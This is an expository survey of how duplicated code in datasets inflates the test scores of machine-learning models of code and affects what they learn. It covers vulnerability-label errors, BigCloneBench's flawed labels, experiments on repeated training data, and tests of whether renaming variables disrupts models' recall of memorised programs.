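In the "distinct tokens" column, files also count as copies if they differ only in spacing, comments or the order of their tokens. The last column gives the share of files without a near-duplicate, which here means another file with about 80% of the same tokens.

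Most of the copying comes from libraries that programmers include in their own projects. JavaScript's package manager, npm, downloads libraries into a folder inside the project, and many people upload that folder to GitHub. Máj (2023), one of the *DéjàVu* authors, reports in the thesis *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* that these folders held 70% of the JavaScript files, but that 89% of the remaining files were copies too. Near-duplicates often come from code generators. In a random sample of 20 near-duplicate pairs in Python, 17 were start-up code generated by the web framework Django.

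Simple filters leave many duplicates in the data. The most common file in every language was the empty file, with about 2.2 million copies in Python alone, yet leaving out all files with fewer than 50 tokens hardly changed the percentage of duplicates. Choosing popular projects helped more, but 28% of the Python files and 44% of the JavaScript files in the most popular ones were still copies.

### What duplicates do to an average

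In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) worked out how copies affect a test score and distinguished three kinds of duplicates. In-train duplicates are copies within the training set, and they make a model give extra weight to the repeated file. In-test duplicates are copies within the test set, so one result counts several times. Cross-set duplicates appear in both sets, so a model can get them right by memorisation.

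A test score is an average over the test files. It predicts how well a tool will perform in use only if each file is drawn independently from the code that people will give the tool. Copies break this assumption because a second copy of a file adds no new evidence. Copies may also differ from the code people use the tool on. For example, someone who copies a file pastes in the whole text, so a completion tool never has to predict it token by token.

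Suppose a dataset has *N* files, of which *U* are distinct. The share of redundant copies is *d* = (*N* − *U*)/*N*, and

measured score = (1 − *d*) × unbiased score + *d* × duplicates' score

The unbiased score counts each distinct file once, and the duplicates' score is the average over the redundant copies.

For example, suppose a test set of ten files contains five copies of one file, on which the model scores 0.9, and five other files, on which it scores 0.4. Six files are distinct and the other four are duplicates, so *d* = 4/10. The unbiased score is (0.9 + 5 × 0.4)/6 = 0.483, and the duplicates' score is 0.9. The measured score is therefore 0.6 × 0.483 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.65.

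This correction removes only the repeated counting. If the model scored 0.9 on the copied file because the file was also in the training set, 0.483 still includes that score, and the model's score on new code is 0.4.

Suppose a share *s* of the test set has copies in the training set, and the model's accuracy is *y* on that share and *u* on the rest. The measured accuracy is then too high by *s*(*y* − *u*). Since *y* cannot exceed 1, these copies can inflate the score by at most *s*(1 − *u*).

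### Duplicates in ten datasets

Allamanis then searched for near-duplicates in ten public datasets used to train models of code. The creators of all ten had already taken steps to remove exact copies.

| Dataset | Redundant copies | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Python-150k | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
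| Java-Large | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Python docstrings v2 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The last column shows the expected share of test files with a duplicate in the training set if 60% of the files are randomly assigned to training. It is higher than the share of redundant copies, *d*, because either member of a pair can end up in the test set. If all duplicates come in pairs, the pairs make up 2*d* of the dataset, and a test file from a pair has a 60% chance that the other copy is in the training set, so the expected share is 0.6 × 2*d* = 1.2*d*. For the Java GitHub Corpus, where most groups are pairs, this gives 29.8%, very close to the figure in the table.

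Concode, which has by far the most duplicates, consists of single functions instead of whole files. The other datasets might also show more duplication if their files were cut into functions. Keeping all of a project's files in the same split reduces the overlap between training and test data. In Java-Large, this lowers the share of test files with a copy in training from 24.1% to 8.9%.

### Accuracy with and without copies

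To measure the effect on scores, Allamanis trained a simple neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript-150k from the few tokens before it. He tested it with and without cross-set duplicates in the test set, removing in-test duplicates in both cases, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

The network predicted 55.1% of all tokens correctly with cross-set duplicates and 49.1% without them. For identifiers, accuracy was 17.7% with the duplicates and 8.6% without.

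According to the paper, duplicates inflate scores by up to 100%, and users see performance up to 50% worse than reported. Both figures describe the same result for identifiers, where duplicates raise the score from 8.6% to 17.7%. That is an increase of 106%, and the reverse change is a decrease of 51%. For all tokens together, the increase is only 12% and the decrease 11%.

Duplication inflates scores most for identifiers because they are hard to predict in new code. Almost any name could follow `for` in a Python program, but a copy has the same name as the original. Brackets and keywords follow much the same patterns everywhere, so a model gains less on them from having trained on a copy.

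Removing duplicates from the training data as well barely changed these results. Accuracy was then 49.2% for all tokens and 8.3% for identifiers, so nearly all of the inflation came from the choice of test files.

Allamanis repeated the comparison with other models. JsNice suggests variable names for obfuscated JavaScript, and PHOG completes code. Neither is a neural network. The last model in the table translates Python functions into documentation, and its BLEU score measures how closely the output matches what the programmer wrote.

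| Model and task | With copies | Without copies | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JsNice, naming variables (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% | 37% |
| PHOG, completing identifiers (accuracy) | 61.4% | 48.9% | 20% |
| PHOG, completing text strings (accuracy) | 43.9% | 25.6% | 42% |
| code2vec, naming methods (F1) | 51.0 | 44.7 | 12% |
| Translation model, writing documentation (BLEU) | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

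The drop for JsNice is larger than the number of copied files would suggest. Copied files would have to contain at least 31% of the test's variables to raise accuracy from 34.4% to 55.0%, even if JsNice named all of those variables correctly. But only about 24% of the test files were likely to have copies in the training set. Copied files therefore probably contain more variables than average, so a count of duplicate files can understate their effect on a score.

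The gap between the two test scores also widened when Allamanis lengthened the vectors in his simple network. He attributes this to larger models having more capacity to memorise. A larger model can therefore beat a smaller one on a test with duplicates even if it is no better on new code.

None of these models was a transformer, and the effects may differ in size for transformers. They could be larger, because transformers have far more capacity to memorise and can build any name from pieces. Allamanis's network could predict only the 10,000 most common tokens, so it got every other name wrong, even in a copy. But copies can raise a model's score less if it already does well on new code. If a transformer is right 95% of the time on new programs and 24% of the test programs are copies, its measured accuracy can be at most 1.2 points too high.

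### Copies and wrong labels in vulnerability data

Later work on vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether a function contains a security flaw, includes transformers. Most datasets for this task come from commits (recorded changes to a project) that fix known flaws. Dataset creators label the old version of every function changed by such a commit as vulnerable and the new version as safe. These labels are often wrong because the commit may also change functions that had no flaw.

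Wrong labels and duplicates are separate problems, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) report figures for both in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They counted a test function as a duplicate if the training set contained the same text, ignoring spacing. Their label figures come from experts' checks of small samples.

| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with a copy in training | "Vulnerable" labels that are correct |
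|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 12.7% | 25% |
| CVEfixes | 18.9% | 52% |
| CodeXGLUE | 0.6% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 0% | 86–92% |

CodeXGLUE has almost no copies but some of the worst labels. Ding and colleagues built their own dataset, PrimeVul, from four older ones by removing copies and using stricter rules for labels. These counts don't include copies in a transformer's pre-training data.

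Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 score was 68.26 out of 100 on BigVul's test set but only 3.09 on PrimeVul's. Fine-tuning on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 18.05. CodeBERT followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on BigVul, it scored 62.88 on BigVul and 4.49 on PrimeVul, and fine-tuning on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score to 20.86.

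Exact copies cannot explain most of this fall. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of flaws the model finds. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 68.26 requires a recall of at least 52%. Copies made up 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, so they can account for at most 12.7 points of that recall. PrimeVul also has different labels, a smaller share of vulnerable functions, and test functions that are newer than its training functions. The comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

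Leakage can also involve functions that are not exact copies. Ding and colleagues found that one commit often fixes the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and that a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set. Their PrimeVul dataset therefore keeps all functions from a commit in the same set. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) does this too, using PrimeVul as its main dataset and splitting three others by commit.

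Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, compared seven vulnerability datasets, each made up of pairs of functions before and after a fix. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs were redundant copies of other pairs, but in BigVul fewer than 0.1% were. In 94% of BigVul's remaining pairs, the code was the same before and after the fix. These are probably functions that the commits did not change, which BigVul includes as safe examples, so the figure does not measure wrong labels.

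Li, Bui and colleagues also trained UniXcoder, a transformer similar in size to CodeBERT, on several of the datasets. They then tested it on BenchVul, a new collection they had checked by hand, which shared no functions with the training data.

| Training data | Score on the same dataset | Score on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

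The model trained on CVEfixes lost less than the one trained on BigVul, though it should have lost more if duplicates were the main cause of the falls. The model trained on TitanVul, a cleaned dataset from the same study, did better on BenchVul than on its own test data. The two tests evidently differ in difficulty, so a fall from one to the other does not measure how much duplicates inflate scores.

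Even a different public dataset may contain code that the model was trained on. Li, Bui and colleagues found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's samples also occur in DiverseVul, one of the datasets that Ding and colleagues used to build PrimeVul.

Wrong labels can raise scores even when no code is duplicated. If a dataset often labels harmless functions as vulnerable because a certain kind of commit changed them, a model can learn to make the same error and be scored as correct on the test. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels were wrong in the real-world datasets it examined.

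In the largest check of the labels so far, *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) had AI agents run the code and try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, and left most of the rest undecided. Two experts who did not know the agents' decisions reviewed 581 cases and agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the corrections.

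Zhang and Chen then scored five existing detectors, without retraining them, against the corrected labels. F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. The corrected data also leaves out the undecided functions, which may explain some of the drop.

Duplicates can also lower a score if their labels disagree. Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared in the three datasets with the label "safe". A model that memorises one copy with its label then gets the other copy wrong. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so they matter mainly to researchers who combine datasets.

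Models got the low scores on PrimeVul when judging a single function from its text. Those scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do when they can run a program, as Zhang and Chen's agents did.

### The labels in BigCloneBench

BigCloneBench, the best-known dataset for clone detection, contains more than 8 million pairs of Java methods. High scores on it have several causes, and duplicate methods are a minor one. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) reports that 14,679 of the 14,891 methods used to form the dataset's positive pairs are unique.

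However, the roughly 8.5 million pairs are built from fewer than 15,000 methods, so each method appears in more than a thousand pairs on average. If researchers split the pairs at random, nearly every method will be in both the training set and the test set, even though no pair is. Removing duplicate pairs would not prevent this overlap.

The labels in BigCloneBench are a bigger problem. People judged whether each method performed a given job, such as copying a file, even if it also did other things. Software then labelled every pair of methods that shared a job as clones. A method that mainly uploads files to a server could therefore count as a clone of one that only copies a file.

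Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from the BigCloneBench category with the least similar text, which contains about 95% of the pairs labelled as clones. They estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in this category do not do the same thing overall. They also estimate that 128 of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench contain results that these labels could affect. The dataset's creators intended it to measure how many clones with similar text a tool detects, and the criticism does not apply to that use.

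The imbalance between labels also makes high scores easy to get. The released version has 8,584,153 positive pairs and only 279,032 negative ones, so a program that always answers "clone" gets an F1 score of 0.98.

Variable names provide another shortcut. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which positive pairs in BigCloneBench tended to share identifiers, while negative pairs did not. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite a related result in which a simple linear model scored well just by matching names. A high score on BigCloneBench could therefore come from memorised methods, matching names or imbalanced labels, and removing duplicates would fix none of these problems.

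### When copies belong in the test

Duplicates inflate a score only if they make up a larger share of the test than of the code the tool is used on. The makers of JsNice told Allamanis that people often submit files that combine parts of various projects and libraries. Many submissions therefore contain code that was in JsNice's training data, perhaps in a slightly different version. Recognising that code is part of the tool's job, and Allamanis agrees that the training data and the test should both include duplicates in that case. The 34.4% accuracy without duplicates would be too low an estimate for these users, but it is the better guide for someone who wants to restore code that has never been public.

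The same reasoning applies to a security tool that checks projects for old copies of libraries with known flaws. The tool should recognise code from its training data, but its success at this is poor evidence that it can find new flaws.

The score a user can expect depends on how much of their code is copied. In the earlier example, where the scores were 0.9 on copies and 0.4 on new code, a user who submits equal amounts of each should expect 0.65, while one who submits only new code should expect 0.4. Researchers can serve both users by reporting the two scores separately.

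## Does duplicated code change what a model learns?

Duplicates can raise a model's test score without changing the model. In the main comparison, Allamanis tested the same JavaScript network on two sets of files, one with copies of its training files and one without. To find out whether duplicates change the model itself, researchers need to train two models, one on data with duplicates and one on data without, and test both on the same new code.

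A change in the model's representations is harder to define, because two networks can have completely different vectors for `total` and still compute the same thing. For example, one network's vectors might be rotated copies of the other's, with later matrices that undo the rotation. It is therefore better to say that duplicates distort a model's representations if these contain less usable information about new code than those of a model trained on the same number of tokens without the duplicates. For instance, a probe might predict a variable's role less accurately, or the vectors for `f` and its renamed copy might be further apart relative to those for unrelated functions. The difference would also have to exceed the usual difference between two training runs on the same data. Better vectors for programs in the training data would indicate memorization rather than distortion.

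### Meeting the test programs during pre-training

Hernández López and colleagues measured how much CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions used to pre-train CodeBERT and several related models, overlaps with smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. CodeSearchNet contained exact or near duplicates of 22.8% of CodeTrans, a dataset for translating Java into C#. It also contained duplicates of 15.0% of Python-150 and 13.8% of TL-CodeSum, which pair Python and Java functions, respectively, with English descriptions. The overlap was below 5% for two other datasets, FunCom and BigCloneBench.

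They then pre-trained two new models, each on about 129,000 functions, of which 100,000 were the same CodeSearchNet functions for both. For the first model, here called the exposed model, they added the roughly 29,000 functions that overlap with the fine-tuning datasets, and for the second they added the same number of functions that don't. After fine-tuning both models on the same task, they tested them on the test programs that were only in the exposed model's pre-training data.

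The table shows how many more points the exposed model scored than the other one, averaged over ten runs. The first three tasks use BLEU. The search score depends on how high the right function ranks among 1,000 candidates. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Describing Python functions | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
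| Describing Java methods | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Finding Python functions | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA keeps them fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them, while prefix tuning trains extra vectors placed before the input of each layer. All the gains were statistically significant with LoRA and prefix tuning, but with full fine-tuning, only the gains in describing Java code and finding Python functions were.

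Hernández López and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites some of what the model memorised. The results for Java descriptions don't fit this explanation well, because the gain was largest with full fine-tuning. The lighter methods had larger standardised effects on that task, but only because their scores varied less from run to run.

The large gain in translation is surprising because CodeSearchNet contains no C#. The exposed model had seen the Java methods but not their C# translations. It had also seen functions from the fine-tuning datasets' training sets, so the gain may come from more training on similar code. Comparing the two models on test programs that neither had seen would help show whether the gain came from exposure to the test methods or to similar code.

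Most of these gains would barely change a published score, because only part of each test set overlaps with the pre-training data. Copies make up 13.6% of the Java description test set, so a gain of 1.25 points on them raises the overall score by 0.17 points. An exception is translation with prefix tuning, where the overall score would rise by about 2.5 points.

### What frozen layers reveal

In a more direct test of representations, Hernández López and colleagues froze the lowest layers of their 12-layer encoders after pre-training, then fine-tuned only the layers above them for code search. Fine-tuning can't change frozen layers, so the upper layers had to use the representations that pre-training produced. The table shows the average change in search score, in points, for each additional frozen layer.

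| Model | Test programs in the exposed model's pre-training data | Other test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Not exposed | −0.37 | −0.38 |

Freezing ten more layers would lower the exposed model's score by about 2.5 points on programs from its pre-training data and 4.1 points on others. Pre-training therefore seems to have made its representations of familiar programs more useful for search. On unfamiliar programs, its score fell only slightly faster than the other model's, which is at most weak evidence of distortion. These slopes also don't show which model scored higher to begin with.

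As with the exposed model, the advantage of the published versions of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder on programs in their training data tended to grow as more layers were frozen, with correlations of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91 respectively. The model trained on none of these programs showed no significant trend, so the growth is probably not just because these programs are easier to find with frozen layers.

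This experiment varied whether a model was trained on a program, not how many copies it was trained on, so it cannot show whether training on many copies of a file does any harm.

### Training with and without duplicates

Allamanis trained several models with and without duplicates and tested both versions on data free of duplicates.

| Model and task | Trained with duplicates | Trained without duplicates |
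|---|---|---|
| code2vec, naming methods (F1) | 44.71 | 46.04 |
| JavaScript network, all tokens (accuracy) | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| PHOG, completing identifiers (accuracy) | 48.94% | 49.05% |
| PHOG, completing text strings (accuracy) | 25.62% | 24.51% |
| JsNice, naming variables (accuracy) | 34.44% | 29.41% |

Allamanis concludes that training on duplicates almost always makes a model worse, perhaps because the model uses some of its capacity on them. The table supports this only weakly. Removing duplicates improved code2vec by 1.3 points, made almost no difference in two rows and hurt performance in the other two. JsNice lost five points, which Allamanis attributes to its smaller training set. He also points out that this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from that of having less data.

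Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem in *The Stack* by training every model on the same number of tokens, about 236 billion. Their models were generative transformers with 350 million parameters, trained on Python files from GitHub. The dataset contained no exact duplicates, so the comparison covers only near-duplicates. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 generated programs passed the tests. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python problems described in English.

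| Training data | Benchmark | With near-duplicates | Without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences only | HumanEval | 27.2% | 37.0% |
| Permissive licences only | MBPP | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| All licences | HumanEval | 36.7% | 44.0% |
| All licences | MBPP | 53.6% | 61.0% |

Leaked test problems can't explain the improvement. Removing near-duplicates left fewer files that contained HumanEval problems. When Kocetkov and colleagues also removed the remaining ones, the HumanEval scores in the table changed by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, down for one dataset and up for the other.

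Less repetition overall also doesn't explain the improvement. Removing near-duplicates shrank the permissively licensed Python data from 191 to 80 gigabytes. The number of training tokens stayed the same, so the model must have gone through the smaller collection more than twice as often. It still did better, so repeating everything evenly seems less harmful than repeating the most-copied files.

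This is the best evidence here that duplicates make a code model worse at new tasks. But *DéjàVu* found that many near-duplicates come from code generators, so removing them raises the share of human-written code in training. That could help even if repetition itself did no harm.

### When a small part of the data repeats many times

Researchers can isolate the effect of repetition by choosing the repeated examples at random. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) did this, mainly with English text, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical experiment, 90% of these tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

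The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text only about as well as a normal model half its size.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with rough numbers for the loss, a measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of 0. If the large model memorises the repeated 10% and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss on the training data is

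0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is lower than 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse on new text. Memorising a tiny sample takes little capacity, and a large sample repeated only a few times is too hard to memorise. Between these extremes, the model can memorise the sample, but doing so uses much of its capacity.

### Damage to copying

Hernandez and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models, focusing on induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If `total +=` has occurred before and the model reaches `total` again, an induction head attends to the earlier `+=` and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The head applies the same general rule to any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorising the pair.

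Repetition harmed copying more than overall prediction. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated at the most harmful rate, a model could do only as well as one a third of its size at predicting a paragraph that had already appeared several times. On a measure of how well attention heads find the right earlier token, the models performed on average like ones 32% smaller. On ordinary text, they performed like models at most 15% smaller.

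After "Pot" in a later occurrence of "Potters", a one-layer model trained without repeats gave the ending "ters" a probability above 97%, while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4%.

A code model needs to copy in this way when it writes an unfamiliar variable name for the second time. If duplicated code damages copying, it could make a model rely more on familiar names. That is only a conjecture, because Hernandez and colleagues measured models of English. The evidence about induction heads is also mixed. Repetition damaged them disproportionately only when a small share of the tokens was repeated, and in a two-layer model the researchers could not tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads had interfered with it.

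They also ran the main experiment on Python code, with half of the training tokens coming from repeated data. Again, an intermediate number of repeats harmed the models most, but the results were noisier. The models went through the Python dataset about twice, and it may have contained unintended copies.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the damage lasts. They pre-trained models on text in which 90% of the tokens were repeats, at the most damaging rate of repetition, and then fine-tuned them on Python. The models soon forgot most of the repeated text, but they still predicted Python only as well as models 1.6 times smaller trained on it from scratch, so the harm extended beyond what they had memorised. The harm may not be permanent, since in one comparison a model pre-trained on repeats eventually caught up with one pre-trained on unique text.

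### How much computation repetition wastes

Because every model received 100 billion tokens, the smaller models trained for unusually long and the larger ones too briefly. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the amount of text with model size. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text, with 10% of the tokens coming from repeated documents.

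The damage was also greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case for the largest model was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times, while for the smallest it was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. The worst cases raised the loss on new text by only 1.0% to 4.2%, but loss falls slowly as computation increases, so making up for even a small rise takes much more computation. The largest model did no better than one trained without repeats with 67% as much computation. That percentage comes from a curve fitted to only six training runs, so it is less certain than the finding that intermediate repetition does the most damage.

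Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. In their example, the regression lacks some of the features that determine the answer, and their effect acts as random error. Suppose each example has an error with variance 1. The errors of *r* different examples partly cancel, so their sum has variance *r*, whereas *r* copies of one example have the same error, so the sum has variance *r*². The regression therefore fits the error as if it were a real pattern. So damage to induction heads isn't needed to produce the peak, though it may be one result of memorisation in transformers.

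### Why several passes over the same data can be harmless

Training on the whole dataset several times harms a model much less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 8.7 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens of web text. A model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

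From about 180 training runs, they estimated how much fresh text repeated text is worth. If a model makes *R* extra passes over *U* different tokens, the repeated data is worth about as much as

*U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*^(−*R*/15))

tokens of fresh text. Four passes mean *R* = 3, which gives 3.7*U*, close to the 4*U* that entirely new text would provide. Sixteen passes give about 10.5*U*, and no number of passes gives more than 16*U*.

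These results are consistent with the damage from repeating a small sample, because four passes over the data repeat every document equally and give none extra weight. In the worst case for Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model, some documents appeared 155 times and the rest once. Copied code on GitHub is closer to that case, since some library files appear in a great many projects and other files in only one.

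Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from deduplication on 19 language tasks, whereas models trained on The Stack clearly improved with it. Their deduplicated dataset was much smaller, so the model went through it four times, but by their own estimate this repetition should have hurt performance only slightly. Code may benefit more from deduplication because it contains more copies, or because the copied files are less useful to learn from.

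### Exact copies and near-copies

The experiments with repeated text used exact copies, while code mostly repeats with small changes. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured this repetition in the version histories of software projects, which developers of code models increasingly use as training data. The history of a typical project contained the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Removing exact duplicates did not reduce the repetition, because each version differs from the one before. Chopra notes that no one has measured how such near-copies affect training.

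Near-duplicates could help or harm what a model learns. Suppose the training data contains a hundred copies of `f`, each with a different name for `total`. The model can't predict the name's first occurrence by memorisation, but it can predict the later ones by copying, so this kind of repetition might strengthen the general rule. But if a hundred versions of a long file differ in only a few lines, nearly all of the text is repeated exactly and may do the same harm as exact duplicates. The models trained on The Stack performed better without near-duplicates, but that comparison doesn't distinguish between kinds of near-duplicate.

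The most harmful number of repeats may also differ between code and English. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters for one pass over a million short passages. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 2.56% of passages from The Stack but only 0.015% from web text. These figures exclude passages the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. If models memorise code this much more easily, a number of repeats that does little harm in English might do more in code, or memorising code might take up less of the model's capacity.

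### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured a code model's representations while controlling the number of copies in its training data. Hernández López and colleagues controlled exposure but not the number of copies. Hernandez and colleagues did control that number, but they examined attention heads only in models of English.

In the missing experiment, researchers would train code models of the same size on the same number of tokens. In each training set, 90% of the tokens would come from the same distinct programs. Depending on the set, the other 10% would be new code, exact copies, consistently renamed copies or lightly edited copies. Researchers would choose the programs to copy at random, so that the copies would not be unusually simple or machine-generated. They would also vary how often each copy appears and train several models on each set from different random starting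 points.

All the models would then process the same new programs, none of which had near-duplicates in any training set. Probes could test how well each model's representations record a variable's value or role, before and after renaming. The researchers would also need activation patching to check whether the models use this information. They could also test whether each model can copy a random variable name. If models trained on renamed copies did this better than models trained on exact copies, some duplication would be making code models less dependent on names.

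## Do familiar names help models recall memorised code?

Copies of a program usually keep its variable names. A model that memorises a much-copied function may therefore store a name such as `total` together with the loop around it, and the name could later act as a cue for recalling the rest. Renaming the variable would remove that cue, so the model would have to work out an answer it could otherwise recall. Some of the model's apparent sensitivity to names would then be lost recall of code that it memorised partly because the code was duplicated.

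Two earlier results fit this idea: duplicates inflate scores most for identifiers, and GPT-5.2 scored lower on altered versions of a public benchmark. But both have other explanations. Better evidence would be effects that confusion over odd names alone would not produce. If models rely on recall, renaming should do more harm to programs from the training data than to new ones, and the harm should grow with the number of copies. The models should also sometimes give a remembered answer after the question has changed.

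### Four ways to rename a program

Le and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on two sets of Python programs, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval consists of classes (groups of related functions) with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, while names in LiveCodeBench typically have about two. The researchers replaced the original names with ones that were neutral, misleading, taken from an unrelated field, or made of look-alike characters.

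Renaming lowered GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other models lost 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o graded the summaries, including its own. Shown a class that implements the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o recognised the game under the original names but described the renamed code line by line. On LiveCodeBench, summaries lost only 3.4 points on average, and Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 77.5 to 78.2. Memorisation isn't needed to explain these results, because renaming removes clues to the code's purpose.

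Output prediction is a better test because the code still determines the answer. Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to trace them step by step. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original names | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
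| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

On ClassEval, too, look-alike names lowered scores the most, by 9 points on average. That average depends heavily on DeepSeek V3, whose score fell from 90.0% to 69.3%, and the set is so small that a single program accounts for 2.7 points.

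On LiveCodeBench, the average loss from renaming ranges from 3 points with misleading names to 14 with look-alike ones. All four kinds of renaming remove the original names, which should have about the same effect each time, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the new names. If none of the new names help, losing the original names can explain at most the smallest loss, about 3 points. This limit is approximate, because a misleading name may still give a useful hint. For example, `compute_max` is the wrong name for a function that sums, but it does suggest that the function returns a number.

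### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues then tested for recall directly. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed each program's correct output, and counted how often a model gave the output for the old input instead. For `f`, the new list might be `[5, 6]`, for which the right answer is 6. A model that answers 14 has given the answer for the old list, `[3, 4, 7, 10]`. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a wrong answer would often match the old one by chance.

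| Model, on LiveCodeBench | Old answers, original names | Look-alike names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these three models gave more than two old answers on ClassEval, even with the original names, so that half of the test provides almost no evidence about whether familiar names help recall.

Le and colleagues conclude that names help models recall memorised answers. GPT-4o's fall from 13 to 2 is hard to explain by chance, but chance could explain its fall to 5 and both of Llama's falls. A model could also give an old answer without remembering it, if the new input differs from the old one in a single element and the model overlooks the change. But renaming would not obviously make that mistake rarer, so recall is the more likely explanation for GPT-4o.

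However, reduced recall does not explain the lost accuracy. Misleading names removed nearly all of GPT-4o's old answers but lowered its accuracy on the original inputs by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names left more of the old answers in place but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer, yet its accuracy fell by 7.5 points with look-alike names. Perhaps GPT-4o could work out most of the answers it had memorised, so losing access to them would do little harm.

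### What else makes a new name difficult?

Look-alike names are unfamiliar, hard to tell apart, and likely to split into many tokens. Any of these traits could lower accuracy on a program the model has never seen.

Neutral names such as `var1` and `var2` also replace the originals, but they are shorter and easier to tell apart than look-alike names. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered scores by 7 points less on average than look-alike names did, so at least some of the harm from look-alike names probably comes from their similarity or their length. Le and colleagues did not separate these two causes, which would require testing clearly different names that split into the same number of tokens as the look-alike ones.

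A result on code completion also limits how much familiar names can matter. Shen and colleagues gave four models the opening of each HumanEval function, without the English description, and had them write the rest. HumanEval dates from 2021, so the models could easily have memorised its solutions. Replacing the original names with neutral ones lowered the share of correct completions by only 1.7 points on average, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 86.2% to 89.4%. Using names from an unrelated program lowered the share by 19 points. Both kinds of renaming remove the original names, so most of the 19-point drop must have come from the misleading meanings of the new names.

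### The same task, seen and unseen

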